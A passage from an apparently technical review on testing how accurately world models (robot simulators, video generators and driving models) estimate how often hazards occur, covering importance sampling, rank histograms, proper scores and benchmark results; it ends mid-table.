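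Such a collection cannot show whether a model's estimate of hazard frequency is right, because the tester decided how many hazards to include. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 90% of falls (its recall) and 5% of safe crossings (its false alarm rate). On 100 falls and 100 safe crossings, it raises 95 alarms, and 90 are correct. On 100,000 ordinary crossings, 100 of which end in falls, it raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Fewer than 2% of these alarms are correct, and the model predicts falls about 51 times as often as they happen.

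That leaves ordinary recordings, in which each situation occurred once and had one outcome. A single safe crossing is consistent with both a 0% risk and a 33% risk. With many crossings, however, we can test the estimate by comparing each real outcome with several imagined ones (see "Ranking the real outcome among imagined ones" below).

### Making the hazard more common

A tester with a simulator can reduce the number of runs by making the hazard more common and correcting for this afterwards, which is called importance sampling. If p is the true probability of a run and q its probability in the altered simulator, each run that ends in a hazard counts as p/q hazards:

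estimated frequency = (1/N) × (sum of p/q over the runs that end in a hazard)

Suppose the robot falls into the stairwell in 1 of 1,000 crossings. The tester makes the simulated floor wetter so that every way of falling becomes a hundred times more common. The robot now falls about 100 times in 1,000 runs, and each fall counts as a hundredth of a fall. This gives an estimate of 1 in 1,000 with a standard error of about 10%. Reaching the same precision on the original floor would take about 100,000 runs.

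Now suppose loose boards cause as many falls as slips do, so the true frequency is 2 in 1,000, but boards never come loose in the altered simulator. The estimate still settles at 1 in 1,000, and more runs only make it look more certain. The altered simulator violates the condition that Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) state in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*: any hazardous run that is possible in the original simulator must also be possible in the altered one.

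Meeting that condition may not be enough. Suppose falls from loose boards occur in the altered simulator only once in 100,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs will contain none of them 99% of the time, and the estimate will then be half the true value. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single such fall counts as 100 falls and pushes the estimate to about 10%, which is fifty times too high. The estimate is therefore right on average but wrong in nearly every test. When a test contains no such fall, the weights don't reveal the error, because the only large weight belongs to a fall that didn't happen. Yang, Mittal and colleagues note that the observed weights cannot show that the altered simulator covers hazards nobody has observed.

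One study applies importance sampling to language models, changing their weights to make rare outputs more common. Its tests cover more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples from an altered GPT-2 gave estimates that were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of repeated runs. That is impressive for so few samples, but correcting for the altered weights requires the exact probability of each text, which a language model provides. Nobody knows the exact probability of a real robot's path. Importance sampling inside a world model is possible, but it only reduces the computation needed to estimate how often the hazard occurs in that model.

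### Ranking the real outcome among imagined ones

For ordinary recordings, the test compares one real crossing with 16 imagined crossings, which the world model generates from the same start under the same policy. It ranks all 17 by how close the robot came to the stairwell. If all 17 come from the same distribution, the real crossing is equally likely to have any rank. With K imagined crossings, each rank has a probability of 1/(K + 1), or 5.9% for K = 16.

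This holds whatever the distribution is, so a tester can combine ranks from hundreds of different rooms without knowing the true probabilities in any of them. Weather forecasters have long used this test, and *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to video models of driving. If the model is right, the real distance should fall outside the range of the 16 imagined distances in 2 of 17 cases, or 11.8%.

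The shape of the rank histogram shows what kind of error the model makes. *EnScale* (2025), a paper on simulating regional climate, explains that a U shape means the imagined outcomes vary too little, while a dome means they vary too much. If the real distance usually ranks near the bottom, the model places the robot too far from the stairwell.

The test is only valid if the tester treats real and imagined crossings alike. Liu and colleagues do not allow anyone to discard imagined outcomes that look implausible. If a sensor reports every distance above three metres as three metres, many of the 17 values may be equal. The tester must also rank the real value at random among any values equal to it, because always ranking it lowest would make a perfect model fail.

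A model can pass this test without using any information about the situation. Suppose half of all crossings go by the wall, where the closest distance to the stairwell is exactly 300 cm, and half go along the edge, where it is exactly 10 cm. One model uses the route and always predicts the right distance. Another ignores the route and draws each imagined distance at random from past crossings, so about half of its 16 distances are 300 cm and half are 10 cm. The true distance then ranks in the upper half for crossings by the wall and in the lower half for crossings along the edge. Over all crossings, every rank is equally common, because the true distance and the 16 imagined ones are all random draws from the same collection. Liu and colleagues prove this in general.

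Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the same way. If a model places the robot too close to the stairwell on dry floors and too far away on wet ones, the combined histogram may be flat. *EnScale* therefore also uses a separate histogram for each location.

Ranks are also of little use for checking the hazard itself. If the only outcomes are "fall" and "no fall" and the risk is 1 in 1,000, nearly all comparisons are 17-way ties, which the tester breaks at random. With a model that never predicts a fall, the real outcome would take the top rank in 5.98% of cases, compared with 5.88% for a correct model. That difference would reach two standard errors only after about 250,000 crossings. In Liu and colleagues' driving data, hard braking was too rare to test for almost all of the models. Ranking a distance works with fewer recordings, but it mostly tests ordinary crossings and barely tests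 the rare ones that end in a fall.

### Why a proper score is needed as well

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. For distances, a common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the average distance between the imagined values and the real one, minus half the average distance between pairs of imagined values. Lower scores are better. In the example above, the model that uses the route scores 0 cm and the one that doesn't scores 145 − 72.5 = 72.5 cm, although both have flat rank histograms.

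For a yes-or-no hazard, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a fall counts as 1 and a safe crossing as 0. The four imaginary models from the first section have the following expected scores if the robot takes each route equally often.

| Estimates | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| True frequencies | 0.072 |
| Halved model | 0.079 |
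| Flat model | 0.090 |
| Reversed model | 0.128 |
| Coarse model | 0.145 |

Even the true frequencies score 0.072 rather than zero, because chance determines which crossings end in a fall. Anything above that is the model's error. The flat model is perfectly calibrated on average, but it scores worse than the halved model, which understates every risk above zero. The coarse model scores worst, even though a shield with a 5% limit would make the right decision on every route using its estimates. So a proper score detects a model whose estimates don't depend on the situation, but it does not replace a test at the threshold the shield will use.

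### Why averages hide hazards

Suppose a robot's log of 100,000 steps contains 100 falls, all among the 1,000 steps it took at the edge. The true risk is 10% per step at the edge and zero elsewhere. A model that never predicts a fall is right 99.9% of the time, and one that assigns a 0.1% risk to every step is perfectly calibrated overall, but neither gives the edge a higher risk than anywhere else.

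The Brier score barely separates a model that never predicts a fall, or one that always predicts a 0.1% risk, from a perfect model. It is 0.001 for the first, almost the same for the second, and 0.0009 for the perfect model, which predicts the true risks. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, separates them better. It is 0.0033 for the perfect model, 0.0079 for the model that always predicts 0.1%, and infinite for the model that never predicts a fall, because that model gave zero probability to a fall that happened.

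A simpler remedy is to check calibration separately for the steps at the edge, where the models predict a 0% or 0.1% risk of falling and the robot falls 10% of the time. This only works if the tester thinks to check the edge and has enough data from there. Even 300 steps without a fall only show that the risk is below 1%. Checking many groups also causes false alarms, since about five in a hundred groups will fail a test at the 95% level even if the model is perfect. The tester must also form the groups using only what was known before the outcome, because even the true probabilities look far too low among crossings selected for ending in a fall.

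Calibration can also differ between short-term and long-term predictions. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) describes a medical model whose probabilities were corrected using held-out data. Its calibration error still generally grew as it predicted further ahead using its own earlier predictions as input.

### Calibrated models for planning

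Correcting a world model's probabilities before planning with it goes back at least to *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019). The paper opens with the example of a car whose overconfident model overlooks a possible collision. After each round of data collection, the method trains the world model on part of the data and a second, much smaller model on the rest. The second model learns how often events happen when the world model assigns them a given probability. If events assigned a probability of 80% happen 60% of the time, the planner uses 60%.

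On HalfCheetah, a standard task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, their system matched or exceeded the best earlier results with half as many samples as the leading method. In tests that involved choosing between options with uncertain rewards, the correction raised the total reward on four real datasets, in one case from 208 to 604, and made little difference on two artificial ones. These gains in reward and learning speed do not show that the corrected models predicted more collisions.

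Malik and colleagues also prove that a policy has the same average value in a calibrated model as in the real environment. This holds only if the model is calibrated for the situations that the policy meets, and the flat model lost its calibration as soon as the robot changed its routes. Malik and colleagues warn that calibration alone is not enough, since a flat model can be calibrated too.

The correction cannot add information that the world model lacks. It uses only the model's probability, so if the model assigns 0% at the edge and by the wall, both places get the same corrected value. In the log with 100 falls, that value would be 0.1%, as in the second useless model above.

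Learned models are still often overconfident. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* compared four robot dynamics models with held-out runs and found that all of them predicted too little random variation, by one to four orders of magnitude. This may do little practical harm here, because the method under test does not use the predicted variation.

### A verified model that still loses

So far, the test cases have come from the situations in which the robot would use the model. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows what can happen when they come from other situations. In that paper, a large language model writes the rules of a board game as code. This code is the world model, and a planner runs it to search for good moves. The planner may use the code only after the code has correctly predicted the result of every move in a sample of games between players who move at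 random.

The main experiment uses a small chess-like game on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. An added rule gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves. This rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. By the (1 − r)^N formula, a sample of 40 random games has a 36% chance of containing no game decided by this rule, and a program without the rule can then pass with a perfect score.

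Planners play longer games than random players and reach the 100-move limit much more often. Aguilar Martín estimates that the rule decides about half of their games. That figure is probably too high, since only 43% and 28% of games between planners reached the limit in two separate measurements. Either way, the incomplete program predicts a draw at move 100, so a planner using it assigns no value to being ahead in pieces by then, while its opponent does.

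To measure the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín had a planner with a hand-written version of the incomplete rules play 2,400 games against one with the correct rules. It scored 40.4%, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both planners had the correct rules. The missing rule therefore lowered the score by about nine percentage points (95% interval 6.5 to 11.7). Yet the incomplete model was right about at least 98% of the states that its own planner visited, so average accuracy on those states would have done little to reveal the problem.

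Programs written by the language model did worse. When the instructions left out the rule, nine of 20 programs passed the test, and in all nine cases the sample happened to contain no game decided by the rule. Those nine scored 34.5%. When the instructions included the rule, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%. Showing the language model examples of the rule did not repair the programs. Even when the error messages included the correct result next to the wrong one, the language model did not produce the missing rule in any of 12 attempts.

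Aguilar Martín constructed this case deliberately, after trying several added rules in Connect Four and finding none that was both rare in random play and important in good play. In small games with complete instructions, programs that passed the test were also right, or almost entirely right, about the states the planner visited. The danger arises when the planner regularly visits states that the test cases almost never include.

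A second game, Beacon, is an extreme case of this. Each of two players must make eight safe moves in a row, with two options each time, and then guess a hidden fact about the other. Random players both survive to the guess in only 1 of 65,536 games, while competent players always do. Aguilar Martín built a model whose only error concerns that final guess. It made no mistakes in 8,156 checks across 2,000 random games, then lost all 1,200 games it played. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 games without a mistake put the chance of meeting an error below 0.15% per game. That bound was correct for random play, but competent players meet the error in every game.

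Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner that used the correct rules exposed the error, because every competent game reaches the final guess. If competent players encountered the error in only 1 of 1,000 games, the tester would again need about 3,000 of their games for a 95% chance of finding it.

The 3/n rule also requires the tester to draw the sample after the model is finished. In the chess experiment, the language model wrote and corrected its programs using the same 40 games that later served as the test. Aguilar Martín derives a limit that still holds when the test games are reused this way, but it grows with the length of the program. A program of 10,000 bits, just over a kilobyte, needs about 7,000 error-free games before the limit drops below 100%.

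## Experiments in which the true frequency can be measured

A model of a board game can be checked against the game's written rules. The four studies below instead check models of physical systems against known odds or repeated runs. The typical error ranges from about five percentage points for a point moving in a plane to thirty or more for video models and simulated robot arms.

### A moving point with two controls

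*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) reports the most accurate estimates. The system is a simulated point in a square, and the hazard is leaving the square. Random pushes disturb the point, most strongly around one spot. The point heads in one direction for a while, then in another, and a fixed controller then steers it back to the start. Since the speed is fixed, two angles determine the path the point would take without the random pushes. Brogat-Motte and colleagues call this pair a control.

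The algorithm starts with one control that it can assume is safe. In each round, it runs a control many times and records how often the point is inside the square. It then fits a smooth function that predicts the probability of being inside the square for any pair of angles and any time, with an uncertainty that grows with the distance from the controls already tried. For the next round, it picks a control whose prediction is highly uncertain, but only if a pessimistic estimate of the risk is within a limit. The limit was 10%, 30% or 50%, and one version of the algorithm had no limit.

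After 1,000 rounds, Brogat-Motte and colleagues compared the predictions for 1,000 randomly chosen controls with the frequencies in 100 simulated runs of each control. The last column of the table gives the root mean squared error.

| Permitted risk while learning | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | 84 points |
| 30% | 0.52 | 72 points |
| 50% | 0.37 | 61 points |
| No limit | 0.0023 | 5 points |

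With each of the three limits, the model did worse than a constant guess of 50%, which would have a mean squared error of at most 0.25. This is probably because of how it handles untried controls. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the safety probabilities measured so far, and each weight shrinks towards zero with distance from the measured control. Far from the data, the predicted probability of being safe is therefore close to zero, whatever the true probability is. Most of the error probably comes from harmless controls that the model predicts to be unsafe.

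A shield can tolerate errors in that direction because its estimates only need to be accurate for the actions it allows. The paper's theorem guarantees accuracy only for controls that the algorithm has certified as safe, but there is little direct evidence for those controls. For three of them, the positions predicted under the 10% limit closely matched ten simulated runs each.

The version with the five-point error could leave the square whenever doing so was informative. So a model can learn hazard frequencies well in this setting, but this one did not explore safely while learning them. Some of the error may come from the measurement, since a frequency measured in 100 runs has a standard error of up to five points. An error of five points is small enough to tell a 30% risk from a 10% risk, but not a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

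The problem is much easier because each control consists of only two angles. If 1,000 controls are spread evenly over two angles, neighbouring ones are about 11 degrees apart, so a new control is always close to several that the algorithm has tried. With ten angles, 1,000 controls would cover only about two values per angle.

The probability is also easier to learn because the random pushes make it change gradually with the angles, even though the point either leaves the square or stays inside. Similarly, if a robot steps beside a stairwell and its landing point varies with a standard deviation of one centimetre, it has a 0.1% chance of falling when it aims three centimetres from the edge and a 16% chance when it aims one centimetre from it. The distance over which this probability changes depends on the robot's imprecision, so a more precise robot would have to try more closely spaced steps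 to learn it.

The model also avoids the accumulating errors described by the simulation lemma, because it predicts the probability at each time directly from the control, without using its earlier predictions as input.

Even with these advantages, the guarantee requires many runs. For a sufficiently smooth system, the number of controls grows as the inverse cube of the permitted error, and the guarantee holds if the number of runs per control grows as the cube of the number of controls. Halving the error could then take eight times as many controls and 512 times as many runs of each. If all constants were 1, a thousand controls would need a billion runs each. Brogat-Motte and colleagues used 200 runs per control, and the version without a limit still did well, so the theorem is probably far too pessimistic for this system.

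Their safety level also differs from one minus the hazard frequency, because it is the lowest probability, over all moments, of being inside the square at that moment. If a different 5% of runs is outside at each of ten moments, the safety level is 95%, but half of all runs leave the square at some point. The two measures agree when the robot does not return from the hazard, as with a fall into a stairwell.

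### Coins, dice and roulette wheels in video models

A video model generates a video from a starting image and a text description of the action. Many researchers now treat such models as world models, although the state is hundreds of thousands of pixels instead of a few numbers. A coin toss has known odds, unlike the driving scenes of Liu and colleagues, so the tester only needs to generate the same toss repeatedly and count the outcomes.

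*PAWBench* includes 25 scenes with known odds, such as coin tosses and spinning wheels. Eleven video models each generated 50 videos per scene from the same image and text, and a separate AI model identified the outcome in each video. The total variation distance between the generated and true frequencies averaged 31.2 percentage points. For a fair coin, that would mean 81 heads and 19 tails in 100 tosses. The best model averaged 20.5 points and the worst 43.1. Sampling error explains only a small part of this, because models with exactly the right odds would have averaged less than 9.22 points in 99% of simulated repetitions.

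Errors in identifying the outcomes could matter more. On 888 videos with a clear outcome, the AI model and a panel of people agreed in only 81.3% of cases. Systematic mistakes could make a fair coin look biased, although random ones would make a biased coin look fairer. Mislabelling 19% of the videos can change the total variation by at most 19 points, which would leave about 12 of the 31 points, still more than sampling explains.

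The other 25 scenes in *PAWBench*, such as flipping a bottle, have outcomes that we can list but whose odds are unknown. Depending on the model, 50 videos showed on average between 42% and 72% of the possible outcomes. Estimating frequencies from these videos would give the missing outcomes a frequency of zero, though some may be rare enough that even a perfect model could miss them.

*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on six models and nine scenes, with 32 videos for each of the 54 combinations. Of these combinations, 44 had enough readable videos for a statistical test, and in 28 of them the models' frequencies differed significantly from the true ones. The other 16 tests are inconclusive, because 32 videos are enough to reveal only large errors.

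The usual error was to produce a few outcomes far too often. In all 32 videos from Veo 3.1, a Google model, the die landed on the same number. A model that gets the odds right for two outcomes may still get them wrong for twenty. HappyHorse, another model, correctly sent a ball down the two arms of a fork equally often, but it drew the same one of twenty lottery balls in every readable video.

Part of the problem may lie in how the models generate videos rather than in what they have learned. Most have a guidance setting that makes videos follow the text more closely but vary less. One of the six models lets users change this setting. When Sadeghi and colleagues lowered it, the outcomes became less concentrated, but more videos were unreadable.

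Some of the generated videos can't be read. In some roulette videos the ball never settles in a pocket, and no model produced more than three usable videos of a double pendulum. Both benchmarks calculate frequencies from the readable videos only. This doesn't bias the frequencies if every outcome is equally likely to be unreadable. Sadeghi and colleagues found signs that this is true in their scenes, but it may not be true of accidents. If 10% of the generated runs end in a crash, half of those are too garbled to read, and all the safe runs are clear, the measured crash frequency would be 5.3%. The way unreadable videos are counted also affects which model looks best. Cosmos 3 Super has the lowest error in *PAWBench* but the second-worst overall score in *CaliBench*, which counts unreadable videos against a model.

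A planner most needs the predicted odds to change when the situation changes. *PAWBench* tested this by changing one detail of a scene. When the change affected the physics, such as tilting a pencil before it falls, the predicted frequencies changed too little or in the wrong direction. They also shifted when the only change was a piece of text that could not affect a ball falling through pegs. A robot that relied on such a model to compare two routes could choose between them based on an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the carpet.

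Training on more examples of an outcome did not fix this in *PAWBench*'s experiment with the falling pencil. The researchers trained five versions of one video model, changing only the share of training videos in which the pencil fell to the left. They then tested each version on an upright pencil, which should fall left half the time, and on one leaning left, which should always fall left. No version got both scenes right. When 80% of the training videos showed left falls, the leaning pencil always fell left, but the upright one also fell left in 98% of the generated videos. When 20% did, the leaning pencil fell left only half the time, and the upright pencil's rate of left falls was off by 18 percentage points, about as much as before this training.

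This was a small experiment with one object and one model. If the result generalises, adding accidents to the training data would make a model predict accidents more often everywhere, including where they are unlikely. That could correct the overall rate, but the robot still could not identify which route is dangerous.

Neither benchmark tests a world model trained on a robot's own log, and both represent the action as a line of text rather than a motor command. A specialised model could do better on the situations it was trained for.

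### The same robot policies in the model and outside it

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models that predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. A policy chooses its actions from the generated images until the run ends. The same policy also runs from the same starting scene in a reference environment, the simulator or physical robot whose outcomes count as the truth. The two runs may diverge after the first action, so Zhang and colleagues compare frequencies over many runs.

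Their main results come from RoboTwin, a simulator of a two-armed robot, where they ran each of five policies 50 times on each of 20 tasks, for 5,000 reference runs in total. They also repeated the reference runs to see how much the frequencies vary by chance. Another 400 runs used a physical humanoid robot, with four policies for each of two tasks, sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes. Each frequency comes from only 50 runs, so a failure rate of 10% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

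A failure here means the robot did not complete its task, for example because it dropped a cup. Many of these failures would not count as hazards, but their frequencies can be checked the same way. Experts sorted the failures into planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution failures, such as losing hold of the right one. For each type, Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of all runs that ended in it in the world model and in the reference environment, and took the absolute difference between the two shares.

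On RoboTwin, this difference averaged 15.9 points for the best world model and 33.5 points for the worst. The difference between the two sets of reference runs was 6.1 points, so chance accounts for only part of the error. When Zhang and colleagues extended 3,500 failed runs, only 17 succeeded, so stopping the generated runs too early doesn't explain the error.

They also recorded the stage of the task at which each failure occurred. The table shows results for one policy that had to arrange blocks by size, both in the reference environment and in a world model called A2World. The numbers are percentages of all runs.

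| Stage of the failure | Reference | A2World |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the small block | 2 | 12 |
| Grasping it | 66 | 20 |
| Moving it to the right | 0 | 10 |
| Placing it | 16 | 44 |
| Later stages | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 88 | 90 |

A2World's total is almost exactly right, but it shows less than a third of the real grasping failures and nearly three times as many placing failures as there really were. An engineer who relied on it would work on the wrong part of the policy. Across all tasks and policies, the stage-by-stage differences totaled 63 to 82 points, depending on the world model, compared with 9 points between the two sets of reference runs.

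### Why a correct success rate is not enough

A success rate determines only the sum of all failure frequencies. Suppose the robot from the first section gets stuck in 15% of crossings and falls into the stairwell in 5%, so it fails to reach the desk in 20%. A world model in which it gets stuck in 19% and falls in 1% has the right success rate but underestimates the frequency of falls by a factor of five.

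Researchers often use an even weaker test, checking whether policies that succeed more often in reality also succeed more often in the world model. They measure this with a correlation, where 1 means perfect linear agreement and 0 means no linear relation. A correlation ignores errors of scale, so the model from the first section that halves every risk would score 1.

DW05, the best of the seven world models on this test, had a correlation of 0.60 for success rates but only 0.05 for the frequencies of failures at particular stages. Noise can't explain the difference. Although the frequency of failure at any single stage is lower and therefore noisier than the overall rate, the two sets of reference runs correlated with each other at 0.94 for success and 0.90 for stages. The other six models showed little agreement even for success rates, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.26.

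A world model that overestimates how often an early failure occurs can also make later failures look rare. In one task from LIBERO, a simulator of a single robot arm, three policies had to put a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce into a basket. They failed to grasp the soup in 18%, 36% and 26% of reference runs, but in 100%, 100% and 98% of runs generated by the world model DreamDojo. Almost no generated run got past this first stage, so the estimated frequency of every later failure was close to zero, regardless of how well DreamDojo would have predicted it.

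The same could happen with a stairwell at the far end of a corridor. If the simulated robot keeps getting stuck at the door, it never falls, so the estimated hazard frequency is misleadingly low. One remedy is to measure the later risks separately by starting some imagined runs from real states further along. The overall frequency would still depend on how often the real robot gets that far.

### Where success turns into failure

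Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy unreliable. In both simulators, they moved, turned or resized one object step by step until the policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring settings in each simulator. Picking the largest differences from only ten runs per setting exaggerates them, so they measured every pair again with ten new runs per setting before comparing it with the world models.

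On RoboTwin, the world models predicted too small a change in success rate in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two of the seven world models predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. The best model for each kind of change correctly predicted whether the success rate would rise or fall in 69% of cases when the object moved, 59% when it turned and 76% when its size changed. Repeating the reference runs gave the right direction in 95% to 100% of cases.

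The 95.2% figure may understate how sensitive the world models are to such changes. The 420 comparisons are not independent, because all seven models use the same 60 pairs. Also, when the real success rate drops from 100% to 0%, a model can only match or underestimate the drop. More importantly, the pairs come from the places where the real success rate changes most steeply, and each world model ran only at the two settings of a pair. If a model's success rate dropped as suddenly as the real one in the bottle task, but 20 degrees further on, the model would show no change between the two tested settings, just like a model in which turning the bottle never matters. Running the models over the whole range of angles would distinguish these cases.

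A misplaced boundary is still a serious error for a shield, because the shield must decide at a particular angle. But a model can understate a change in danger while overstating the danger itself. In a LIBERO task, turning a book from 40 to 50 degrees reduced the success rate from 100% to 70%, while three world models predicted 0% at both angles. They missed the change because their predictions were far too low, and a robot that relied on them would not have attempted a task it could do reliably at 40 degrees.

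Predictions of this kind also explain some of the very low scores on LIBERO, where no model got the direction right in more than 18% of cases for any kind of change. A tie counts as wrong, so a model that predicts failure everywhere scores zero, which is worse than guessing.

### Task size, failure data and horizon

The error measures in the table below differ slightly, but all of them are in percentage points of frequency.

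| Setting | Typical error | Error expected from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Moving point, no risk limit | 5 | up to 5 |
| Video scenes with known odds | 31 | below 9 |
| Failure types on RoboTwin | 16 to 34 | 6 |
| Failure types on LIBERO | 27 to 38 | 5 |

The moving point is the smallest system and has by far the smallest error, but its model also learned from up to 200,000 runs of that system alone. The video models had not been trained specifically on the dice and wheels they had to predict. HappyHorse's results with the fork and the lottery are better evidence that the number of outcomes matters, because both come from the same model.

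Data on failures matter for the moving point, where lifting the risk limit reduced the typical error from 84 points to 5. The limit kept the algorithm away from dangerous controls and also from safe ones that it could not yet certify, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The pencil experiment suggests that, besides having enough failures in its data, the model has to learn which features of the scene make failures likely.

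There is less evidence about the horizon. Sadeghi and colleagues regenerated some of their videos at a uniform five seconds, instead of three or four, and the results barely changed. The runs in *WorldFailBench* are much longer and feed generated images back into the model many times, and theory predicts that errors will accumulate in such runs. But Zhang and colleagues tested complete systems and did not vary the horizon separately, so it is unknown how much of the error comes from the horizon.

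Nearly all of these failures are common, and the policy in the block task failed in 88% of its runs. The rarest outcome in *CaliBench*'s roulette scene is green, with a probability of 1 in 37, and a perfect model would still produce no green in 42% of 32-video samples. A small sample can show that a model produces a rare outcome too often. In an animated scene where balls fall through ten rows of pegs, one model put far too many balls into the two leftmost bins, which should catch about 1%. The opposite error is much harder to detect, because in 50 runs a hazard with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is practically indistinguishable from one that never occurs.

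## Tests against recorded driving

Measuring how often very rare hazards occur takes far more data than a laboratory can produce, and road traffic has produced more than any other activity in which researchers use world models. Human drivers average about one crash per million miles, according to *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023). Deaths are rarer, at 1.26 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2023, according to *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Estimating a rate with a standard error of 10% requires about 100 events, which means about 100 million miles of driving for crashes and about 8 billion for deaths.

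Both kinds of crash records are incomplete. Police reports cover millions of crashes but contain little about the seconds before them, and Li and colleagues note that 30% to 40% of minor or non-injury crashes are missing. Sensor recordings show those seconds in detail but include few crashes. SHRP 2, an American study of everyday trips, covered millions of miles but captured only one to two thousand crashes, most minor. Researchers can therefore check a model's overall crash rate fairly well, but they have little data for checking the risk it predicts in a particular situation.

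### Why risky moments in the logs end safely

Driving world models mostly learn from datasets of ordinary trips, which contain almost no collisions. Even when a pedestrian steps in front of the car, the next few seconds almost always end safely because the driver reacted. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* calls this survivorship bias, because a model trained on the data learns what follows a dangerous moment almost entirely from cases that ended well.

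A safe ending is often the correct prediction. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car 1,000 times and the driver brakes in time in 999 of them. The hazard frequency under that driver's policy is 0.1%, so a model that predicts 0.1% is right. But a planner also needs to know what happens if the car does not brake. A collision is then nearly certain, and the log contains almost no cases where the car does not brake. The model may have learned that braking prevents the collision, or only that scenes with a pedestrian in the road end safely. Both fit the log equally well, but in the second case the model predicts a safe ending whether or not the car brakes. A longer log from equally careful drivers would add very few cases that distinguish the two.

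### Half a second before a crash

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* measured the bias using 100 dashcam recordings of accidents involving the car with the camera. For each recording, three models were given one image from shortly before the crash and the car's recorded path, and each generated a four-second video. Human judges decided whether each video showed a collision, without knowing which model had produced it.

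Two of the models, Vista and GEM, already existed and had learned mainly from routine driving. The researchers trained the third, which they call a neutral world model, on both routine driving and real accident videos, with crashes making up 41% of the training samples. They also gave extra weight to the parts of the image showing other road users, because the background otherwise dominates the training loss.

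The table shows how often each model generated a collision. The safe clips in the third column come from the same collection as the accident clips, and those in the last column come from nuScenes, a dataset of routine city driving.

| Model | Half a second before a real crash (100 scenes) | Safe clips from the accident collection (50) | Safe clips from nuScenes (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | at most 1% |
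| GEM | 12% | 2% | at most 1% |
| Neutral model | 86% | 8% | at most 1% |

At 30 miles per hour, a car travels almost seven metres in half a second, so most of these crashes were probably unavoidable by then, and a good model should predict nearly all of them. The researchers also started the videos 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds before the crash, where Vista and GEM generated even fewer collisions. Those results are harder to judge because two seconds before a crash, the situation might still have ended safely, and the test includes only scenes that ended in a crash. Even a perfect model would therefore miss some unknown number of the crashes.

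The safe clips from the accident collection show that the neutral model does not generate a crash every time it is given dashcam footage. The falling-pencil experiment in *PAWBench* would suggest a worse result, since adding training examples of one outcome there made that outcome more common even in scenes where it should not have been. But the neutral model differs from Vista and GEM in more than its training data, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the accident videos.

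The recall test may also be too easy. The models receive the car's path as its position at four later moments, and the spacing of the video frames suggests that all four come after the crash. If the impact stopped the car or pushed it aside, its path may reveal that a crash happened. The researchers smoothed the paths, which hides some abrupt changes but probably not all. The neutral model could have learned this clue from the thousands of crash clips it was trained on. A planner comparing possible actions would not have the clue, because the car's position after a crash is not available in advance.

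### How the collisions disappeared

The researchers sorted the collision-free videos by what had prevented the crash. With Vista and GEM, the most common reason was that the camera car left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by slowing down or stopping. In a second group, the other vehicle kept pace with the car, so the gap never closed, or the whole scene froze. These two groups made up nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. In the rest of the missed crashes, the other road user changed course or vanished. In one recording, a van crosses in front of the car and the two collide. In Vista's version the van disappears, and in GEM's the car stops.

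Leaving the path is the most damaging of these errors for a planner. If the planner evaluates driving on but the video shows the car braking, the two actions look equally safe. A model with this fault can produce realistic videos and still be useless for comparing actions.

### Choosing between two paths

The same study tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. The researchers selected 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. In each scene, two driving policies had proposed different paths, a good one that scored above 0.9 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1 and a bad one that scored below 0.2. A world model generated a video of each path, and a fixed formula scored the videos for safety, progress and comfort.

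The paths chosen this way scored an average of 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the neutral model. Always choosing the better path would have averaged 0.959. Since the bad paths score between 0 and 0.2, Vista led to the right choice in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes and the neutral model in roughly 77% to 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a second test, the researchers pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the path of a slow-moving van with a human driver. They took 30 images from before the dummy started crossing and 30 from when the driver was already slowing down for it. For each image, the models compared driving on with braking, and the driver's actual choice counted as correct. Before the crossing, Vista was right for all 30 images and the neutral model for 27. During the crossing, the neutral model was right for all 30 and Vista for nine. For one image from the crossing, Vista's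 videos scored 0.75 for driving on and 0.59 for braking, while the neutral model's scored 0.06 and 0.98.

The neutral model's three mistakes were all braking too early, just before the dummy moved. The 60 images come from only six trials, so they contain much less information than 60 separate encounters would. Still, neither test has the problem with paths recorded after a crash, and both favour the neutral model. However, they show only that it is better at ranking two options, not that its predicted risks are the right size. The model is also too slow to use while driving, since it takes about 23 seconds to generate a four-second video.

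### From recall to hazard frequency

To find out how often a model would show collisions in practice, we need to know how often they really happen. If p is the share of situations that end in a crash, then

imagined frequency = p × recall + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000, and take the false alarm rates from the accident collection. In 100,000 situations, 100 of which end in a crash, the results would be:

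| | Vista | Neutral model |
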